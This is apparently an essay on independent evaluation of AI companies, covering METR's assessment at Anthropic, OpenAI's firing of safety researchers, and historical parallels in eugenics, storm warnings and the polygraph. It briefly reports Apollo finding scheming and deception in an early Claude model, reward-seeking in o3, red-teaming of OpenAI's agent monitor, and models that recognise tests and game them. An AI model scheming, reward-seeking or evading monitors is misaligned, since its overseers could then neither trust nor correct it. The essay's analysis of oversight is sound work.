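For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control over that version.

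Anthropic now gives METR more access than that. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis but can require them to redact sensitive findings.

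Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies set up a joint business group in 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Accenture is large enough to survive without that business, but it could lose some of it by publishing a damning report.

Evaluators can be useful even when the company sets the terms of the evaluation. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even to its own staff. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version.

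### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed example of what evaluators can do with such access. It examines whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which matters because safety research and regulation might not keep up.

The equivalent of two and a half METR employees worked full-time from 12 August to 29 October on METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models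 themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the estimates.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
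|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not METR's choice of which models to include. The 1.4 figure could mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

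METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates very little weight. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

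### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers largely have to trust METR on this finding, which is among the assessment's most alarming conclusions.

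Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and publishing such details would be inconsistent with its calls for slower development. But the company also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret, and it alone decided what to remove. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

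METR's independence matters more because so much of the evidence is hidden. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period of growing contact and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The check was already under way, but METR had not reached any conclusion. Computing power spent on safety can't be used to build products, so knowing the split would have helped outsiders judge how much the company was giving up for alignment research.

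### The report that understated the acceleration

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR could read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low but thought it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

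Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, went further and said that the company now seemed to have crossed it, according to Mowshowitz.

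On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have contributed, though a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it discloses.

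The criticism of the August report is better evidence of METR's independence than the headline estimate is. Investors might have welcomed the news that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast, but the company gained nothing from hearing that it had understated a risk. In May, METR (2026) had already written that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small survey of how staff used the model.

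METR can therefore find and publish faults in Anthropic's reasoning, which Gyges had doubted, but it can't compel Anthropic to share anything. METR also acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not work if a developer were trying to game them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on a company's employees to tell them what the data mean and which questions to ask. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face.

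OpenAI said an investigation found a pattern of misconduct in how the three researchers handled sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising concerns. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), a spokesperson said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the researchers' contributions to safety.

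The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. In their joint letter, they say Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety" over its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

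OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may legitimately fire someone who leaks secrets, and having METR as a contact would not excuse the leak. The letter also says the relevant rules were still developing during the Hugging Face investigation, which would make honest misunderstandings likely.

Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, which would make a report that finds no serious flaw much weaker evidence that there isn't one. Suppose that an evaluator would find a serious flaw, if one exists, 80% of the time with candid help from staff and 30% of the time without it (invented numbers). After a report that found nothing, an observer who began at even odds would be 83% confident that there was no such flaw in the first case, but only 59% confident in the second.

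The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow METR's work there. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and OpenAI said it agreed.

### Joint papers

Some tests are possible only if the company takes part. Apollo's work with OpenAI on reward-seeking used unreleased versions of o3 from before its safety training. OpenAI staff could also explain how they had trained the model.

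However, the company can choose which projects to help with, and a disappointing result may never be published. As with drug companies' studies, a joint paper that reports a problem, like the reward-seeking paper, deserves more weight than one that reports none.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* had authors from METR, Apollo, the UK AI Security Institute and the leading AI companies, but it counts as one endorsement because they wrote it together. Separate experiments would add more evidence. Evaluators can run them on open-weight models without the developer's permission, though these models are usually some months behind the best closed ones.

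Evaluators can also work with a company by attacking its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems. METR has not verified the repairs.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Other industries have more experience with companies choosing their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

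About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had independent teams repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new arrangements made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.

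The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. METR already refuses payment from the companies it reviews, but those companies still choose whether to invite it back, as the factories did with their auditors. AI evaluators also lack a clear legal limit to measure against, and a second team can't repeat a measurement when the company has redacted the data.

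### Rights of access, protection and money

A legal right of access would make it harder for companies to punish a critical evaluator. Bank supervisors have such a right and METR doesn't, which is one of Gyges's objections to Amodei's comparison. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports this because a subpoena could give legislators the unredacted assessment. Access is of little use without expertise, though, and governments may have to rely on the same few people for it. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office.

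Employees and outside researchers need protection too. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, the federal government or their superiors. It does not mention private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who speaks to one may be at risk. Legislators could extend the protection to approved evaluators, with rules about which secrets employees may share. They could also protect researchers who test public models in good faith, since companies can otherwise suspend their accounts or threaten to sue.

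The third remedy is funding that doesn't come directly from the companies or from their shareholders, such as a small compulsory levy paid into a fund that the companies don't control. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $17 million, more than METR was seeking for all three of its lines of work that year. The money would still come from the company, as the auditors' fees might in Gujarat, but Anthropic could not withhold it from a critic. A government could still withhold it, and American officials have already stopped their own testing centre from publishing its reviews.

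The legal right of access seems the most urgent of these. Better funding would let METR hire more people, but Anthropic could still refuse them access. Once evaluators had both the funding and the right of access, a regulator could assign them to companies at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. That would require several capable organisations, and METR could spare only two and a half people for the most detailed examination of an AI company so far.

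## Eugenics: a donor-funded science written into American law

Like alignment research, American eugenics was a young field that went from a few rich donors to lawmakers within two decades, between 1910 and 1927. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. The two fields are comparable only in that route, not in their content or morals. Eugenics is still a useful test of the argument from adoption, because we now know that Congress, about thirty states and the Supreme Court all adopted a science that was wrong.

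### A widow's gift

The zoologist Charles Davenport ran an evolution research station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, with money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a large private funder of science. In 1910 he persuaded Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, to pay for a second organisation there, the Eugenics Record Office. The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* reports that John D. Rockefeller and others also contributed. Alexander Graham Bell chaired the office's board, which included professors from Johns Hopkins, Yale and Harvard.

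In 1918 Harriman gave the office to the Carnegie Institution. The office's own account, DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, says that a $500,000 endowment came with it, though a later page implies about half that. According to the same notes, the office cost the Carnegie Institution very little after subtracting the endowment's income, though the transfer looked like an endorsement by a leading scientific institution. An institution that is given a laboratory and the money to run it has little reason to check the laboratory's work first.

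The office trained field workers to interview families about their relatives. Some were based at public institutions, such as New Jersey's village for epileptics. The training gave public bodies staff who had learned the subject from a donor-funded organisation, as the fellowships that place AI specialists in Washington do now.

Harry Laughlin, the office's superintendent, wanted its ideas written into law. Some states already had such laws. Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and twelve states had one by 1914. Eugenics Archive's *Sterilization Laws* reports that many of these early laws were legally flawed and failed in state courts, so Laughlin designed a model law that would survive a challenge. *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, by the legal historian Lombardo, lists epileptics, alcoholics, criminals, the blind, the deaf, orphans and the homeless among the people it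 covered. Virginia passed a law based on Laughlin's model in 1924, partly to save money on its fast-growing asylums.

The office stood to gain from such laws. *At a Glance*, a study of its family charts, describes how Laughlin campaigned to have professional eugenicists certify the family analysis behind each sterilisation. The office's field workers already had the training for this work.

### The committee's expert

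In *Biological aspects of immigration*, Laughlin (1920) told the House immigration committee that "trained field workers" were studying the families of people in asylums and prisons to learn how far heredity had made them "degenerate Americans". The committee had invited him, and its chairman, Albert Johnson, later appointed him its "expert eugenics agent". Laughlin could now send out questionnaires free of charge and have the Government Printing Office publish his results. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Propose Biological Tests for Immigrants* describes him touring Europe as the labour secretary's personal representative.

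In his best-known survey, Laughlin compared each nationality's share of prisoners with its share of the population. The historian of biology Allen (2011) explains in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* that this comparison was flawed because Laughlin counted prisoners in 1921 but took the population from the 1910 census, before many of the immigrants had arrived. Suppose a nationality made up 4% of both prisoners and residents in 1921, but only 2% of residents in 1910 (invented numbers). Its members would be no more likely than anyone else to be in prison, but Laughlin's method would make them look twice as likely. Laughlin defended using the older census by arguing that newcomers take time to get arrested. Joseph Gilman of the University of Pittsburgh showed in 1924 that Laughlin had also failed to correct for age and sex, although prisoners and recent immigrants were both disproportionately men.

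The Immigration Act of 1924 set each country's quota by its share of the American population in 1890, when northern and western Europeans dominated. The change cut southern and eastern Europe's share of the quota from 45% to 15%, according to Lombardo's *Eugenics Laws Restricting Immigration*.

Congress might well have restricted immigration without Laughlin. Defenders of American workers wanted less competition, and arrivals had risen from just under 150,000 a year in the late 1870s to over 1.25 million in 1907. In 1911, the president of the Immigration Restriction League asked Davenport, a former Harvard classmate, to help influence Congress. The League already knew which policy it wanted and was looking for a scientist to support it, so its use of eugenics is not evidence that the science was sound.

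### Buck v. Bell

Virginia chose Carrie Buck, a seventeen-year-old unmarried mother, as the first person to sterilise under its new law. Buck's mother was already in a state institution, and officials said both women had inherited "feeblemindedness", a loose term for low mental ability. Laughlin sent a written opinion agreeing with them, although he had never met Buck. Arthur Estabrook, also of the Eugenics Record Office, examined the baby with a nurse and judged her below average.

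The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Virginia law on 2 May 1927. Its ruling, *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision*, repeats the law's statement that experience had shown the importance of heredity in insanity and imbecility. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted the lower court's account of the family and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

By 1927, a legislature, a trial judge and the Supreme Court had all endorsed the science, but their endorsements were not independent. The legislature had used Laughlin's model, the judge had relied on the office's examination of the baby, and the Supreme Court had relied on the legislature and the judge. Nobody in the case seriously tested the science. Later research found that Buck's lawyer had conspired with the institution's lawyer to make sure the law survived, that a relative of Buck's foster parents had raped her, and that her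 daughter made the honour roll at school.

Laughlin had expected a victory to spread such laws to other states, as American Heritage recounts, and he was right. By the early 1930s thirty states had eugenics laws, according to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library at the University of Virginia. Most of the operations came after the mid-1920s. American doctors had sterilised about 3,000 people against their will by 1924, mostly in California. Lombardo puts the eventual total at more than 60,000, under laws in 33 states, and Wellerstein, in *Harry Laughlin's Model Law*, puts it at over 64,000. Nazi Germany borrowed from the model law for its 1933 statute, under which it sterilised more than 350,000 people.

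### Why family records couldn't show a single gene

Davenport's office held that feeblemindedness was mostly a *recessive* trait. A person shows a recessive trait only if they inherit the gene for it from both parents. Someone with one copy is a carrier and appears normal. On average, two carriers pass the trait to one child in four. If both parents have the trait, all their children will have it too.

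In *The Study of Human Heredity*, Davenport, Laughlin and colleagues (1911) told field workers how to collect the evidence. A worker who found a feebleminded person with two normal parents was to assume, as a hypothesis, that both parents were carriers. Each parent would then probably have a feebleminded ancestor, and the worker should "make a special search" for one. Davenport and colleagues also warned workers not to let the theory warp their judgment and told them to confirm statements with a second witness.

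Despite those warnings, a special search would usually succeed whether or not the theory was true. Suppose a worker asks about 30 relatives, and neighbours remember 5% of all people as slow or odd for reasons unrelated to heredity (these numbers are also invented). The worker would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of finding at least one such relative. A second witness would be little help if both had heard the same gossip.

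Much of the information was gossip. One field worker studied the Dacks, a family in Pennsylvania, and described a man who had been dead for almost fifty years. A few of the oldest residents remembered him as a silly old fellow who drank and stole sheep. Allen reports that eugenicists built the family's chart from descriptions like this and attributed the behavior to genes.

Workers also had no firm definition to apply. *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), a review by the editor of the Journal of Heredity, quotes a definition based on whether people can perform their duties in the position of life to which they were born. By that standard, a farmhand and a banker's son with the same abilities could receive different diagnoses.

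Even accurate family charts could not have separated genes from upbringing, because families share homes, habits and food as well as genes. Davenport demonstrated this by accident in 1916, when he published charts that seemed to show people inheriting pellagra, a disease caused by vitamin deficiency. Finding a similar pattern for feeblemindedness therefore couldn't show that it was hereditary.

David Heron, a statistician at the Galton Laboratory in London, tested the theory properly as early as 1913. Under the theory, two feebleminded parents could have no normal children. In the office's own data, Heron found 10 exceptions in one set of 112 cases and 15 in another set of 22, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. A few wrong diagnoses might explain the first figure but hardly the second. He also found people in the tables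 who had "died early" but had married and produced 12 children.

Sterilisation would have worked slowly even if the theory had been right, because most copies of a rare recessive gene are in carriers, who look normal. If 1% of a randomly mating population had a recessive trait and none of them had children, 0.83% of the next generation would still have it. After ten generations, 0.25% would. Legislators had therefore accepted something like a sufficiency claim as well as a claim about heredity, and both were wrong.

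### Public praise and private doubts

Supporters treated the office's backing as a sign of its merit. *To the Rescue* (1915), published in a medical journal, welcomed Harriman's fortune, listed the eminent board and called the field workers' data valuable. The list included "Dr. L. H. Morgan, zoologist", almost certainly a misprint for Thomas Hunt Morgan, the country's leading geneticist. Morgan resigned that same year from a committee of the American Breeders' Association because he thought it claimed more than the science could justify, but he did so in a private letter to Davenport, so the journal's readers knew nothing of his doubts.

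Heron's criticism was public, but few people outside the field would have read it. He and his director, Karl Pearson, were committed eugenicists who feared that careless work would discredit the subject. They also belonged to a rival school that distrusted simple genetic explanations, which made their criticism easier to dismiss. The anthropologist Franz Boas, who opposed eugenics altogether, complained in 1916 that its supporters assumed traits were hereditary instead of investigating whether they were.

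Public criticism from geneticists grew mainly after 1925. That year, Morgan wrote that nobody could claim a single gene for feeblemindedness without defining it better, and that social reform might do more good than eugenics. Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins, also criticised eugenics in print. His colleague Herbert Spencer Jennings had disputed Laughlin's claims about immigrants a little earlier, in written testimony to the House committee. Allen thinks the immigration debates and Buck v. Bell prompted many scientists to speak out. If so, many experts said publicly that the science was poor only after lawmakers had adopted it, and by then the laws were hard to remove.

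### The Carnegie Institution looks again

In 1923 John Merriam, the Carnegie Institution's president, asked Morgan, Pearl and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor. All told him it was mostly second- or third-rate and poorly planned. Their answers seem to have stayed private. Congress and Virginia passed their laws the following year, and the Carnegie Institution kept funding the office for another 16 years.

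Merriam sent visiting committees in 1930 and 1935. The first objected to the field workers' subjective judgments. The second found that hardly anyone had used the records and thought they were unlikely ever to be of value. Allen's *Flaws in Eugenics Research* quotes a committee's complaint that only close friends could know whether a person had traits such as loyalty or a tendency to hold a grudge. The committee considered even eye colour nearly worthless as data when an untrained observer recorded it.

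L. C. Dunn, a Columbia geneticist who served on the 1935 committee, was kinder in *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam*. He called the archive a pioneering effort but thought university laboratories could get much the same results.

The office dropped "Eugenics" from its name in July 1939, and the Carnegie Institution closed it on 31 December. Besides criticism, the reasons probably included Davenport's retirement, Laughlin's illness, and the Depression, which had made it harder to believe that poverty was inherited. In *Statement on Eugenics Research*, Isaacs (2020) apologised on the institution's behalf and said it had recognised in 1935 that the work lacked scientific merit.

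The laws lasted much longer. Congress kept the immigration quotas until 1965, thirty years after the second committee's report. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law on sterilising repeat criminals, partly because it exempted embezzlers but not chicken thieves. States kept sterilising people in institutions until the mid-1970s, and the Court has never overruled Buck v. Bell. The Carnegie Institution could close the office by ending its funding, but repealing the laws required a majority of legislators, over whom the people harmed had little influence.

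### How far the comparison goes

A few donors paid for most of the early work in both eugenics and alignment research. They also paid to train staff, and some of the people they supported became official advisers. RAND's staff sent the Biden White House draft text for its executive order, much as Laughlin supplied a model for Virginia's sterilization law. In both cases, the government mostly wrote into law what the field's members believed. That doesn't make those beliefs wrong, and some other sciences that governments adopted early, such as weather forecasting, turned out much better.

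Claims about AI models are easier to test than claims about human heredity. Geneticists couldn't raise the same child twice in different homes, but a developer can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect and run each thousands of times. This helps with testing method claims, but less with testing the sufficiency claim. Having a test is also not enough, since Heron had refuted the office's main theory 14 years before the Supreme Court relied on the office's work.

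Mistakes in eugenics and alignment research also harm different people. Eugenicists' errors harmed poor families, people in institutions and would-be immigrants, who could do little to resist, and the sterilizations could not be reversed. If alignment researchers have exaggerated the danger from AI, much of the burden falls on AI companies, which can lobby for a rule's repeal. If the researchers have exaggerated how well their methods work, anyone could be harmed, including people who have never used an AI model.

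Critics of eugenics had better access to the evidence, in one respect, than critics of alignment research have. Heron could work in London from tables the office had published, while METR had to go inside Anthropic to see its data and then could not publish most of the best evidence. But critics of eugenics had trouble getting a hearing, since Congress preferred its own expert to Jennings and Buck's lawyer was working for the other side. A House committee and the White House have listened to critics of alignment research. These critics could challenge a bad AI law much sooner than geneticists challenged Laughlin's, but they might not have the data to show what was wrong with it.

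## Storm warnings and the polygraph: two sciences governments adopted early

Eugenics is an easy case for sceptics because lawmakers adopted it and it was wrong. But some methods that governments adopted before anyone could justify them turned out well. In 1861 a British government department began warning ships of storms without a sound theory of the weather, and forecasting later became a mature science. American police and security agencies adopted the polygraph, or lie detector, in the twentieth century, but scientists still doubt that it works well enough for the job.

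### Warnings by telegraph

Robert FitzRoy, who had captained the *Beagle* on Charles Darwin's voyage, ran the meteorological department of the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping. The department originally collected weather observations from ships. In October 1859 a storm wrecked the *Royal Charter*, a modern iron ship, off Anglesey and killed nearly everyone on board. FitzRoy was convinced a warning could have saved them, and the government let him set up a warning service the following year.

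Storms over the British Isles mostly move from west to east, and a telegram could reach a port before the storm did. Telegraph clerks on the coast sent their readings to London. FitzRoy's office there judged where a gale was heading and telegraphed the ports in its path, which hoisted large cones and drums that sailors could see from any direction. The first warnings went out on 6 February 1861. According to FitzRoy, a fleet at Shields ignored them and lost many ships.

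FitzRoy had a theory about warm and cold currents of air, which he thought carried opposite electric charges, but he relied heavily on experience. His deputy, Thomas Babington, described their forecasts as "the result of theory and experience combined", according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *History Group Newsletter* (2015).

### How to score a storm warning

The Board of Trade could check the success of FitzRoy's warnings without relying on his own account. From July 1861, a separate department collected reports of the weather along the coast for 72 hours after each warning. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, includes these figures, which the MP William Sykes took from an official review of the service.

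| Year | Warnings | Right about a gale | Right about wind direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862–63 | 160 | 81% | Not given |
| 1863–64 | 125 | 68% | 52% |
| 1864–65 | 129 | 75% | 33.6% |
| All three years | 414 | 75% | 38% |

A warning counted as right if a gale followed within two or three days. Gales are common in a British winter, so 75% could be impressive or worthless, depending on how often a gale would have come anyway. The percentage also leaves out storms that arrived without a warning. A proper score needs four numbers, as in this invented record of 200 three-day periods:

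| | Gale | No gale |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 10 |
| No warning | 30 | 130 |

Here gales follow 75% of the warnings but occur in only 30% of all periods. A warning is seven times as likely before a gale as before calmer weather (30 ÷ 60 against 10 ÷ 140), so it is useful evidence. But half the gales come without a warning.

The score also depends on what counts as one warning. If FitzRoy warned nine places on the north-east coast and only one recorded a gale, the review counted one success and eight failures, whereas a modern forecaster who warned the same stretch of sea would count one success. For December 1863, counting each place separately gives 236 correct warnings out of 387 (61%), and grouping the places into modern sea areas gives 68 out of 76 (89%). Bigger areas raise the score, but FitzRoy's was also lowered because the observers stood on land, where the wind is usually weaker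 than at sea. Both sides could at least examine the records they were arguing about.

### Suspended for lack of a theory

FitzRoy died in April 1865, and the Board of Trade asked a committee under Francis Galton to review his department. The committee complained that nobody had turned FitzRoy's methods into rules that others could follow. It recommended ending the daily forecasts he had sent to newspapers. But it wanted the storm warnings to continue, and called them "to a certain degree successful" and "highly prized".

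In one of his arguments, Galton wrongly treated the signs of a storm as independent. He imagined a forecast that used three rules of thumb, each right 80% of the time, and calculated that all three would be right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This implied that more evidence would make a forecast worse. But a forecast can still be right when one sign misleads, and several signs of the same storm can support each other.

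The government wanted the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, to oversee the department. The society's council agreed to nominate a committee but refused responsibility for the warnings, because their rules were "mainly empirical". The Board of Trade suspended the warnings on 7 December 1866. The council's refusal was poor evidence that the warnings didn't work, because the council objected to their lack of a theory, and the official review had found them useful.

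Parliament received 28 petitions, with 1,744 signatures, asking for the warnings to return. At the end of May 1867 a deputation of MPs pressed the Board of Trade to restore them, and the new committee risked losing its grant. In late June the committee still declined to issue warnings, although it hoped to work out rules for them "sooner or later", according to Hansard. It gave way later that year, and the Royal Meteorological Society dates the return of the service to 30 November 1867. At first the signals meant only that there was a storm somewhere, and sailors had to work out whether it was coming towards them. Full warnings resumed in 1874, and the department, now the Met Office, resumed public forecasts in 1879.

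The petitions alone prove little, because people will petition to keep almost anything they get free. But a fisherman could lose a day's catch because of a false alarm, or die in a storm that the warnings missed. Support from people who suffered from both kinds of mistake is better evidence than support from a minister or a distinguished scientist.

### How forecasting became sound

Twenty years after the warnings returned, the head of the office said its forecasting principles were still mainly FitzRoy's. Feedback had helped keep a useful service running but had not produced a theory. After 1918, meteorologists in Bergen, Norway, developed a much better account of how storms form and change where warm and cold air meet.

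The Met Office launched its first operational computer forecasts on 2 November 1965. The computer starts from the observed state of the atmosphere, uses the equations of physics to calculate the next state, and repeats the calculation many times. Forecasters can run a new version on past weather, compare the results with what happened, and keep it only if it is more accurate than the old one. The Royal Society's council was right that meteorology needed a theory, but forecasters could warn sailors of storms without waiting a century for it.

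### The lie detector leaves the courtroom

A polygraph records bodily responses, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, reports that an honest person who fears being disbelieved can show the same responses as a liar.

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected expert testimony on a forerunner of the polygraph, a blood-pressure test that a murder defendant had taken. The court required a scientific method to have general acceptance in its field, and looked for that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. The choice of field matters because people who give lie detector tests for a living would be much more likely to accept them.

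Police forces and security agencies could test applicants and staff without a court's permission. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) reports that 62% of American police departments required applicants to take a polygraph, up from 19% in 1964. The federal government had at least 20 polygraph programmes and more than 500 examiners. Congress had by then banned most private employers from using the test but exempted government agencies.

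The polygraph is almost unknown in Europe, according to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*. European police could read the same studies as American police, so American habits and institutions probably explain more of the polygraph's spread than the evidence does.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's committee used 57 studies to measure the polygraph's accuracy, and found most of the relevant research poor. All 57 concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The committee concluded that tests of this kind could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder, because the examiner asks about a whole career and may not know of any offence.

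The committee summarised accuracy as an index, where 0.5 means the test does no better than chance and 1 means it separates liars from honest people perfectly. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86. For its screening example, the committee generously assumed 0.90 and imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. An examiner can set the threshold for failing people low enough to catch most spies or high enough to spare most honest staff.

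| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail (hits) | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass (misses) | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees who fail (false alarms) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the low threshold, a spy is five times as likely to fail as an honest employee. This likelihood ratio is higher than the demanding adopter's ratio of 4 in the earlier example. But only one employee in 1,000 is a spy, so about 200 honest people fail for each spy who does.

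The high threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone honest would be right 99.9% of the time. Passing is also weak evidence of honesty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

Spies may pass the polygraph more often than these figures suggest, because people can deliberately alter the responses it measures. Those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to learn how to pass, and the same applies to AI models that recognise a test.

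### What agencies did after the review

The Energy Department, whose nuclear laboratories had prompted much of the concern, narrowed its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Other agencies continued their screening. In 2019 two psychologists, William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, reviewed the newer research and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the 2003 findings still stood.

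Official use has since grown in at least one area, the search for people who leak to the press. The FBI, the Homeland Security Department and the Pentagon were using polygraphs for this by April 2025, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon was also considering random tests. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) describes a search for leakers among the staff of America's top military commanders. Those tested included some of the highest-ranking officers, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*.

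A leak hunt is a better use of the test than mass screening, because the question is specific and the group is small. If one of 50 people were the leaker and the test performed as it does at the low threshold in the spy example, it would have an 80% chance of catching the leaker, but about eight innocent colleagues would fail too. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn against the certainty such tests appear to convey.

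### Does a lie detector have to detect lies?

The best defence of the polygraph is that people confess when they are tested. According to a Defense Department study obtained or republished by the Federation of American Scientists, most of the damaging information produced by the department's tests would not otherwise have come to light. The National Research Council also thought polygraphs could prompt admissions and deter people from breaking security rules. A security agency might reasonably value both effects.

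These benefits come from people's belief that the machine works, so a convincing fake might do nearly as well. Confessions can therefore justify an agency's use of the polygraph, but they aren't evidence that the science behind it is sound. They also give the agency a reason to avoid studying the test's errors, since a widely publicised study might make people less willing to confess. The council found that the government had made no serious effort to develop the science, despite decades of criticism. It also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions, which would help any spy who passed.

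### Who finds out about a mistake?

In 1975 a polygraph examiner told Minnesota's legislature that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". The Center for Inquiry (2005) uses this example to show why examiners trust the test too much. They usually give it when other evidence is weak, so they seldom find out whether their results were right.

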